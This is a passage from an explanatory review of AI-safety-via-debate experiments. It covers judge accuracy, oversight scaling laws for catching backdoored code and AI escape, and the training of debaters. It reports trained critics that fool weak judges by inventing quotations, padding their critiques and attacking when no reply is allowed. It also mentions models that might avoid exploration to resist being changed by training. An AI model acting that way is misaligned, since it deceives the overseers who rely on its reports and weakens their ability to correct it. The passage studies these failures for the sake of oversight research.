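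Swapping makes the comparison fair on average, but on any given question the honest copy can still have the harder case. When copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated and people judged, 12 percent of the rulings were wrong. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. In 26 percent of these failures, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14 percent it depended on large inferences beyond the text. The most common problem, in 67 percent, was that the honest debater chose its quotations badly. (Some failures had more than one cause.)

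Training can also tilt debates toward the honest side. Chat models trained to be honest often concede when they have to defend a wrong answer. If the dishonest debater always concedes, the judge is always right, but the debates don't test whether the judge could resist a determined liar. Khan and colleagues recommend long stories partly because they contain enough material to make a wrong answer look plausible, so the debaters rarely concede.

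The debaters' jobs can differ too. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one copy of a model proposes a solution and another criticizes it. The models solved 60 to 74 percent of the problems on their own, but they could tell whether a solution was correct 76 to 91 percent of the time. Guessing explains part of this difference, since a critic has only two verdicts to choose from, while a guessed solution almost never works.

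Having the last word seems to matter less. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between debates where both sides spoke at once and debates where one side could answer the other.

### How much skill can the truth offset?

Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first one's expected chance of winning is:

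P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Two debaters with equal ratings are each expected to win 50 percent of the time, and a debater with a 200-point lead is expected to win 76 percent. The GPT-4-Turbo debater in the main experiment and a debater built on GPT-3.5 were about 200 points apart, with ratings of 141 and −60.

Each debater also received one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. The difference between them shows how much it helps to have the truth on one's side. Suppose this advantage is worth 100 points, and the debaters' general skill may differ by 200 points:

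| Honest debater's skill | Its total lead, in points | Its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 200 points above the liar's | 300 | 85% |
| Equal to the liar's | 100 | 64% |
| 200 points below the liar's | −100 | 36% |

In this model, the honest debater is more likely to win as long as the liar's advantage in skill is smaller than the advantage of telling the truth.

Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters built from four language models. The advantage of defending the right answer grew as the debaters became more persuasive. They then staged debates between copies of the same debater and found that judges were right more often when the copies were more persuasive. With GPT-4-Turbo in every role, a judge that couldn't see the story was right 76 percent of the time with debate, compared with 54 percent with consultancy and 48 percent without help. In consultancy, more persuasive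 consultants made the judge less accurate.

These results are encouraging if both debaters improve together, but they don't show that honesty keeps its advantage when only the liar improves. In the example, doubling the advantage of truth to 200 points raises the honest debater's chance of beating an equally skilled liar from 64 to 76 percent. Against a liar who is 200 points more skilled, it only raises the chance to 50 percent.

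The trend was also weaker on a wider range of tasks. Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters in 2024, and all five did better when they argued for the right answer. But on questions where the judge could see all the information, this advantage didn't clearly grow with the debaters' skill, and the judge's accuracy changed little.

### Does debate help a weaker judge?

The same 2024 study tested the gap between debaters and judge directly. Its nine tasks, with 128 questions each, included reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and science. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and four models took turns as judge. On some tasks the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, while on others they all had the same information. For the text-only tasks, the table compares judging a debate with answering the question alone.

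| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better with debate | Worse with debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Debate beat consultancy on both kinds of task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

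When the article is hidden from the judge, debate can help simply by passing along information from it. All four judges did better still when they could read the article, which suggests that much of the gain in the story debates came from the quotations. Consistent with this, Khan and colleagues found that judges who saw only the quotations were more accurate than judges who also saw the arguments, and that judges who saw only the arguments were the least accurate.

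Khan and colleagues had also tried debate without hidden text. With GPT-4 as both debaters and judge, debate beat ordinary prompting on only one of ten benchmarks. A weaker judge, Claude 2, gained nothing from debates between GPT-4 models. They suspected that the judge couldn't reason well enough to use the arguments.

Some of the 2024 transcripts support this explanation. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates about logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. A better debater would have helped little. The judge was the same model as the debaters, so a judge can fail to use a good argument even when it is no weaker than the debater who made it.

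Debate was more useful for catching a model's own mistakes. In one version, a debater defended the answer it would have chosen itself, which was right on 84 percent of the questions with text only and nothing hidden. The judge rejected wrong choices much more often when an opponent challenged them than in the matching form of consultancy, but it also rejected more right choices.

### When the critic knows no more than the judge

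The 2026 experiments used stronger models and returned to questions that the judge could see in full. The judge was given a problem and a proposed solution, and had to decide whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution. In debate, a critic also gave its view, and could agree with the proposer. The problems came from programming contests, mathematics competitions and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles.

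The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognizing correct solutions and a score for recognizing wrong ones. It penalizes judges who approve everything. If 60.8 percent of the solutions are correct, such a judge is 60.8 percent accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post they updated in June 2026, reported these scores for eight pairings:

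| Subject | Debaters | Judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
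| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate improved on consultancy in both pairings in logic, for the larger Qwen models in code and mathematics, and for gpt-oss in mathematics. But debate was clearly better than showing the judge the solution alone in only four pairings, and it was worse for the smallest judge in mathematics. For gpt-oss in mathematics, consultancy lowered the judge's score below its level with the solution alone, and debate only brought it back to that level.

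A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments worried that macro-F1 might favor debate, because consultancy makes judges say yes more often. The researchers responded by reporting ordinary accuracy. Compared with consultancy, debate raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points in both logic pairings, 7.6 points for the larger Qwen models in code, and 2.5 to 5 points in the two mathematics pairings that improved.

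The gap in problem-solving ability between debaters and judge doesn't explain where debate helped. On code, debate helped the Qwen judge but not the gpt-oss judge, even though the gaps were nearly the same. The larger Qwen debater solved 8.5 percentage points more problems than its judge, and the gpt-oss debater solved 8.7 points more than its own.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found a better explanation in the five logic and code pairings. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better or only 0.7 points better. Those judges also checked solutions themselves less often when they had a critic. In a sample of correct rulings that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had verified the solution in 67 to 82 percent without a critic, but in only 16 to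 31 percent with one. With only five pairings, the explanation remains a hypothesis.

Even judges that benefited may have relied heavily on the critic. The larger Qwen judge's recall on code (roughly the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably make more mistakes on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspected that much of the judge's behavior was "rubber stamping".

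A judge like this would be vulnerable to a strong critic trying to mislead it. The critics in these experiments weren't told to do this, and the same commenter called the set-up a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that it wasn't adversarial. The critic and judge always came from the same model family, so they may also have shared blind spots.

### What happens at a gap of 400 points?

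In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how oversight fails as the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees widens. They took general ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and gave each model separate Elo ratings as a judge and as a debater. The formula is the same as before, except the judge now plays against a pair of debaters and wins by choosing the right answer.

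In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, models with higher general ratings were better judges. The debaters' ratings barely changed with general ability, as expected when both sides use the same model and improve together. Success therefore depends mostly on the judge's ability.

For example, suppose a judge with the same general rating as the debaters has a debate rating 100 points above theirs, so it chooses correctly 64 percent of the time. Suppose also that a judge's debate rating falls by one point for every four points its general rating falls. A judge 200 general points below the debaters then has a lead of 50 debate points and chooses correctly 57 percent of the time. A judge 400 general points below them has no lead and chooses correctly 50 percent of the time.

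Engels and colleagues used their fitted lines to estimate success at a 400-point gap in four games:

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer in a party game | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

These estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with an 80 percent chance each would both succeed 64 percent of the time. The table uses the number of steps that gives the best result.

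Debate ranks first among the games largely because its judge can guess. A random judge is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. Debate's 51.7 percent success rate is less than two percentage points better than guessing. In their forum post about *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Subhash, Josh and David wrote that success falls quickly to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. The paper's later version gives debate a floor of about 50 percent, which is no more useful to a developer than zero.

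The estimates also extrapolate beyond the data. The models' general ratings spanned 274 points, from 1,103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1,377 for ChatGPT-4o. The debates used only 20 questions from each of four datasets, and on one dataset, stronger judges were hardly better than weak ones. The calculation also assumes that ratings keep changing linearly, although Engels and colleagues expect a model's performance in any game to level off eventually.

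### How much does a protocol reward the truth?

A judge who always agrees with a usually truthful model is accurate but gives it no reason to avoid lying. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, therefore compare what the same AI would earn by arguing for the true answer and for the false one. They call the result the agent score difference:

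ASD = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the AI argues for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the AI argues for that one. The two come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, the score is about 0.29. If the judge believes everything, both are 1 and the score is zero.

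The researchers tested debate on 100 grade-school math problems. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, which sometimes had a calculator that the judge didn't. The published scores use squared errors instead of logarithms, so by the paper's formula the score is twice the difference between the two probabilities, with a maximum of 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
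|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate's lead over the judge alone is modest. The judge scored 1.24 with no help and 1.42 after a debate in which both sides spoke at once. Because the judge's two probabilities add up to 1 in both cases, these scores mean it gave the right answer an average probability of 81 percent alone and 86 percent after debate.

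Consultancy did far worse than a single argument, apparently because exchanges with the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. Experiments that compare debate only with consultancy may therefore make debate look more useful than it is.

More capable debaters also widened the gap between the rewards for truth and falsehood. But the lying models were following instructions to argue for a wrong answer, and a model that had learned to deceive might do it better. The scores are averages, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest also looking at the worst cases.

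### Do the debaters have to be equally able?

In theory, the debaters often don't need to be equally strong. In doubly-efficient debate and FBS debate, an honest debater who can carry out its own part can beat a much stronger liar, and some of Chen and colleagues' protocols need no Bob. Only prover-estimator debate requires a Bob who can do whatever Alice can. Even when the debaters are equally able, a liar can defeat an honest opponent with an obfuscated argument.

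Despite their number, the experiments provide limited evidence about unequal debaters. Khan and colleagues matched different models against each other to calculate ratings, but they measured the judge's accuracy in debates between copies of the same model. Engels and colleagues treated both debaters as one player. The critics in the 2026 experiments could agree with the proposer, so a strong liar never faced a weaker honest opponent. A direct test would keep the honest debater and the judge fixed, make the liar stronger, and record when the honest debater stops winning.

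These studies also didn't test current models. Their strongest debaters were Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Kenton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was also uncertain whether people will be able to follow and accurately judge the arguments of superhuman AI.

If a gap between the debaters does matter, a developer can't close it by giving the honest side the better model, because the developer doesn't know which side is honest. Giving Bob the better model every time would improve soundness, because it would help him catch a lying Alice, but it would reduce completeness, because it would also help him defeat an honest one. In the Elo example, a Bob who is 200 points more skilled defeats a lying Alice 85 percent of the time when he is honest, and an honest Alice 64 percent of the time when he is not.

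## Does training produce the play that the theorems describe?

Two copies of one model start with equal skill, but training then changes both of them in ways the theorems don't cover. The theorems describe what happens when both debaters play as well as they can, or when neither can gain much by changing strategy. Reinforcement learning reaches that kind of play, if at all, in small steps. The debaters play a batch of debates, and the training program makes the moves that earned more reward slightly more likely. This process could settle on honest play or on something else, or it might never settle.

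### Chasing a moving opponent

In the drug debate, if Bob has learned to check small trials and a lying Alice moves her false entries to old trials, he has to learn to check those instead. If he can check only one of the two groups, training gives Alice a reason to keep switching, because she gets more reward when her false entries are in the group he isn't checking.

The stable outcome is for both to split their choices evenly, but simple training doesn't find it. Let u measure how far Alice is from an even split, from −1 (always old trials) to 1 (always small ones), and let v measure the same for Bob. He catches her with probability (1 + uv)/2. If η sets the size of a training step, each step changes the two numbers like this:

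new u = u − ηv, new v = v + ηu

The distance from the even split, √(u² + v²), grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) at every step. With η = 0.1, the debaters circle the even split and are about 64 percent farther from it after 100 steps. A developer who stops training then gets the version of Alice that the last step produced.

When honesty is a dominant strategy, as in FBS debate, Bob doesn't have to keep adapting to changes in Alice's strategy, so Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable. But Alice still has to learn to find sturdy arguments and answer every subclaim in them. None of the training experiments described below used FBS debate.

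In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best play depends on the current Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against a nearly optimal reply.

Their theorem also gives how close to equilibrium training has to get for its guarantee to hold. If neither debater could gain as much as ε/ρ^(d+1) points per debate by playing better, Alice is right on more than 1 − 5ε of the questions. With ρ = 4, three splits and ε = 0.05, this means that Alice is right more than 75 percent of the time if the possible gain is below about 0.0002 points. For a 95 percent guarantee, the gain has to be below about 0.00004 points. If rewards vary by half a point from debate to debate, a developer would need about 26 million debates to reliably measure a gain of even 0.0002 points.

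### The first attempt to train prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou's experiment, published on June 23, 2026, used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Alice claimed that one option was right and split the claim into subclaims, and Bob gave each subclaim a probability. Both debaters started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about one billion parameters. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge.

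Training ran for up to 100 rounds. After every round, Guan and Hou updated Bob to reduce his Brier score, (y − p)², where p is the probability he assigns to a subclaim and y is 1 if the judge finds it true and 0 if not. Bob would score 0.25 by always answering 50 percent. They updated Alice every fifth round, rewarding her for exposing Bob's errors and for reaching correct answers. A penalty kept her close to the original model.

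Neither debater clearly improved. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Her KL divergence, which measures how far her behavior had moved from the original model's, barely changed. Runs with models of three and eight billion parameters went no better. In a transcript from the three-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims strayed from the topic, and Bob's estimates stayed near 50 percent even though he could read the passage.

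Guan and Hou match each failure to an assumption of the theory:

| What the theory assumes | What they looked at | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's probabilities are good | His Brier score | It varied widely and didn't steadily improve |
| The splits are stable | Whether subclaims stayed relevant | They drifted away from the main claim |
| Each debater learns a good reply | Alice's reward and KL divergence | Her reward was near zero or negative, and her behavior barely changed |
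| The judge is reliable | Whether repeated checks agreed | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

The second failure goes deeper than instability. A stable argument needs subclaims whose truth settles the main claim, and irrelevant subclaims don't settle anything.

In their abstract, Guan and Hou describe agents that converged to strategies that exploit Bob's weaknesses or convey no information. Alice barely changed, so the measurements don't support the claim that she learned to exploit Bob, and it would be more accurate to say that training didn't get started.

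### Was the protocol or the scale to blame?

Guan and Hou worked from the 2025 version of the protocol, whose main theorem contained an error. The error probably didn't affect their result, because it mattered when a skilled, dishonest Bob made his mistakes coincide. They trained Bob to be accurate, but he did little better than chance.

Guan and Hou also changed the rewards. In the protocol, Bob gains whatever Alice loses, and the judge rules only on the last claim. They instead scored Bob directly against the judge's labels for subclaims, which should have made his task easier. They also summarize the theory as saying that honest play earns a positive reward and dishonest play a negative one, but the theorem doesn't separate the two at zero. With ρ = 4 and three splits, it guarantees an honest Alice only 1/256 of a point, so an average near zero doesn't by itself show that she is dishonest.

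Small scale could explain the whole result. Guan and Hou argue that the problem is structural, partly because larger models didn't help. But Alice was updated at most once every five rounds, or 20 times in 100 rounds, and a penalty discouraged her from changing. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds. The limitations Guan and Hou list include small models, shallow debates and the lack of any direct training on how to split claims.

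A useful comparison would train the same model for the same number of updates with a direct reward for right answers. If the model still didn't improve, the debate rules wouldn't be the cause. The existing experiment shows that very small models don't quickly learn to split claims and estimate probabilities. It is weak evidence about what capable debaters would converge to, and Guan and Hou don't regard it as a refutation of the protocol.

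### Does winning more mean being right more?

Other experiments in 2026 used simpler rules, in which Alice proposes a solution, Bob criticizes it and a judge decides whether it is correct. These debates test whether optimizing debaters to win improves accuracy, but they don't test the theorems directly because they are not recursive.

The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues used a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash for both debaters and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent without Bob and 74.7 percent with him. Training directly on the answer key, which developers wouldn't have for the tasks debate is meant for, reached 77.3 percent. Adding Bob closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without him and training on the answer key. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak, since a developer without an answer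 key wouldn't know when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the debaters' play had stabilized by pairing versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in training. Alice kept improving for about the first 40 percent of training and Bob for about the first 25 percent, and they saw no clear cycles. This is the best evidence so far that debate training can become stable. But every opponent came from the same run, so a new Bob trained against the final Alice might find ways to beat her.

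By the end of training, Bob was not honest in any ordinary sense. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but his reward was highest when the judge rejected Alice's answer, even if it was right. He learned to complain about skipped steps and ambiguous wording, and rarely conceded. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, he invented quotations. In early runs without word limits, his critiques grew long and he won almost every debate. The researchers expect training to produce this kind of judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

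A dishonest Bob doesn't contradict the theorems, because completeness means that an honest Alice can beat any Bob. But completeness assumes that the judge doesn't fall for Bob's tricks.

A smaller training run in 2026 shows that a debater's answers can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse. Researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on easier mathematics problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Bob learned to write that a solution looked correct and then attack it in his final turn, when Alice could no longer reply. After the first 50 training steps, the judge rejected many more correct solutions, yet Alice's accuracy kept rising. Kenton and colleagues note that the model had nearly mastered the problems before training, and suspect that this was why the researchers limited how long it could reason. The published curves also come from a single random seed.

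Accuracy can rise under such a judge because training depends on differences in reward. If the judge accepts 20 percent of correct solutions and 10 percent of wrong ones, Alice still earns more reward on average by being correct.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training without changing any model's weights. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the results. The researchers then calculated what would happen if Alice drew n solutions at random and kept the one with the highest score, which is known as best-of-n selection. If the N solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the chance of keeping the one with rank r is:

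(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and n = 10, Alice keeps the top one 18 percent of the time and one of the top ten 89 percent of the time. Increasing n simulates stronger training. The researchers could apply the same selection to Bob, who would keep the critique that most lowers Alice's score.

| Experiment | Alice's reward or win rate | Alice's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini trained without Bob | Kept rising | Peaked at 72.6%, then fell |
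| Gemini trained with Bob | Rose less | Peaked at 74.7% and held |
| Qwen3 trained with Bob | The judge rejected more correct solutions | Rose |
| Best-of-n on programming, without Bob | Rose | Fell |
| Best-of-n on programming, with Bob | Lower than without him | Higher than without him |
| Best-of-n on visual puzzles, without Bob | Rose | Rose by about 20 points |

In these experiments, a rising win rate sometimes meant better answers and sometimes a fooled judge, and a developer who sees only the win rate can't tell which.

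Adding Bob helped on programming, but a Bob who was only given instructions did about as well as one whose critiques the researchers had selected for strength. This seems to conflict with the preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which fixed critics did no better than having no Bob. One possible reason is that best-of-n treats each question separately. In real training, Alice can learn a trick that works on many questions, and a fixed Bob never learns to answer it. Arcadia Alignment also notes that Bob's training may matter only once Alice has learned to exploit an untrained critic.

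One of its examples shows why stronger critiques are not always more honest. A program was supposed to calculate the average number of random steps a walker needs to visit two points on either side of its starting point, and its formula gives 6. A weak critique supported that figure, and the judge put the chance that the program was right at 59 percent. A stronger critique gave the answer as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The program was wrong, but the correct answer is 5. The winning critique reached the right verdict through a wrong calculation, and selecting for wins rewarded it anyway.

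The value of extra turns also varied. Rebuttals raised accuracy on programming and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal from Alice helped a weak judge but made no difference with their standard judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that, without any training, rebuttals neither helped nor hurt.

### What if both sides already play almost perfectly?

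A 2026 experiment updated the 2018 pixel game and used a computer search to choose the debaters' moves, so they didn't have to learn to debate. Each picture had 36 cells, and a small neural network judged it from only four of them. In consultancy, Alice named what the picture showed and chose all four cells. In debate, she and Bob shared the choice.

The researchers used a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best moves instead of always taking the best one, to control how hard the debaters tried to win. When the judge was frozen after training on random cells, stronger play made the consultant's answers less accurate in all six sets of images, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. Under debate, accuracy at full strength ranged from 4.0 points below to 1.8 points above accuracy with random play.

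Bob clearly prevented some cheating but added little else. Averaging the judge's opinion over every choice of four cells came within 2.9 points of the best debate result.

The researchers then retrained the judge on the evidence the debaters selected and let it see Alice's answer. On handwritten digits, the judge was right 94.4 percent of the time with consultancy and 93.4 to 94.1 percent with two-turn debate, depending on the scoring rule. Once the judge had learned how the players chose their evidence, adding Bob no longer improved its accuracy. This result may be specific to simple pictures, where a judge can learn to read selected evidence without Bob's help.

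One of the scoring rules also shows that reaching an equilibrium isn't enough. Under this rule, Bob named his own answer right after Alice, and each player's reward depended on which answer the judge found more likely. Bob often named the same answer as Alice, in which case both earned zero whatever they revealed and had no reason to show useful cells. When the judge couldn't see their answers, it was right only 58 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent when Bob simply attacked Alice's answer.

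### What a developer would have to show

Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would need to establish before relying on a model trained by debate. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Besides a theorem showing that the debate protocol rewards correct answers, the developer needs evidence about training and about how the model behaves in use.

First, training has to get close to a global equilibrium, in which no other strategy would do much better. Flat reward curves show only that small changes no longer help. If Alice relies on jargon, she might gain nothing from using slightly less of it, even if a completely different, honest argument would get a higher reward. Buhl and colleagues note that efficient methods can find Stackelberg equilibria in games small enough to write out as a table, but call this weak evidence about debates between language models.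 Turning a model's intuition into step-by-step arguments could also make those arguments enormous, which would slow training.

Second, the model has to explore enough. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model tries, so it can't reinforce a good counterargument that the model never makes. The model might miss the counterargument by chance, or because it avoids behavior that would lead training to change it. Buhl and colleagues want an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model isn't missing large rewards, but they don't yet know how to obtain one. Their suggestions include using many attempts by a trusted model to estimate how much reward more exploration would add, and training Bob further while keeping Alice fixed to see whether her reward drops.

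More exploration helps only if the reward is right. If the judge wrongly favors long critiques, Bob will discover them sooner by exploring thoroughly.

Third, honesty has to carry over from training to use, where the questions may be different and the model may behave differently. Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training the model while it works. Every answer or action remains open to debate, and the developer updates the model after every k decisions. If a single decision can cost at most r, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned model, grows in proportion to:

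r · k · √T

The average loss per decision therefore shrinks as the model makes more decisions, and four times as many decisions cut it in half. This calculation assumes a perfect training objective. It also does not rule out a disaster before the next update.

To keep the stakes low, the developer runs the research agent for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data center with no outside connection. The agent sends back a report, and the developer then resets the data center. A separately trained copy of the model debates the report several times, and the developer uses the report only if it passes every time. Even with these precautions, Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can currently make a strong case for a model's safety this way.

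### What would count as evidence of honest play?

A convincing experiment would use questions whose answers the researchers know but the judge can't work out alone. Alice's accuracy would have to rise during training and stay high long after her reward levelled off. Researchers should also test her answers without a debate, on new kinds of questions, because a developer may use the trained model that way.

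Researchers would then freeze Alice and train several new Bobs against her, including some with more computing power than the original. If her reward barely fell, the original Bob had probably not missed an important reply. They would also train new Alices to win with wrong answers while Bob kept adapting. If lying still earned less reward than honesty, that would be much stronger evidence than a stable win rate between two debaters trained together. For prover-estimator debate, the theorem gives the margins that these tests would have to meet.

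The starting point should matter little. In some runs, Kenton and colleagues used a prompt that told Alice to give wrong answers. She learned to ignore it, and her accuracy peaked at about the usual level. They call this a mild test, and overriding an instruction is probably easier than removing dishonest habits a model has already learned. A harder test would start with a model that earlier training had made deceptive.

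The experiment should also include obfuscated arguments, whose planted flaws neither debater can find. Guan and Hou suggest leaving this test until the judge gives consistent rulings, Bob estimates probabilities well and joint training is stable. Otherwise, a failure could come from a shortcoming in any of the three. To pass, an honest Bob would have to keep Alice's reward low on the flawed arguments, and an honest Alice would have to keep earning reward on sound arguments of similar length.
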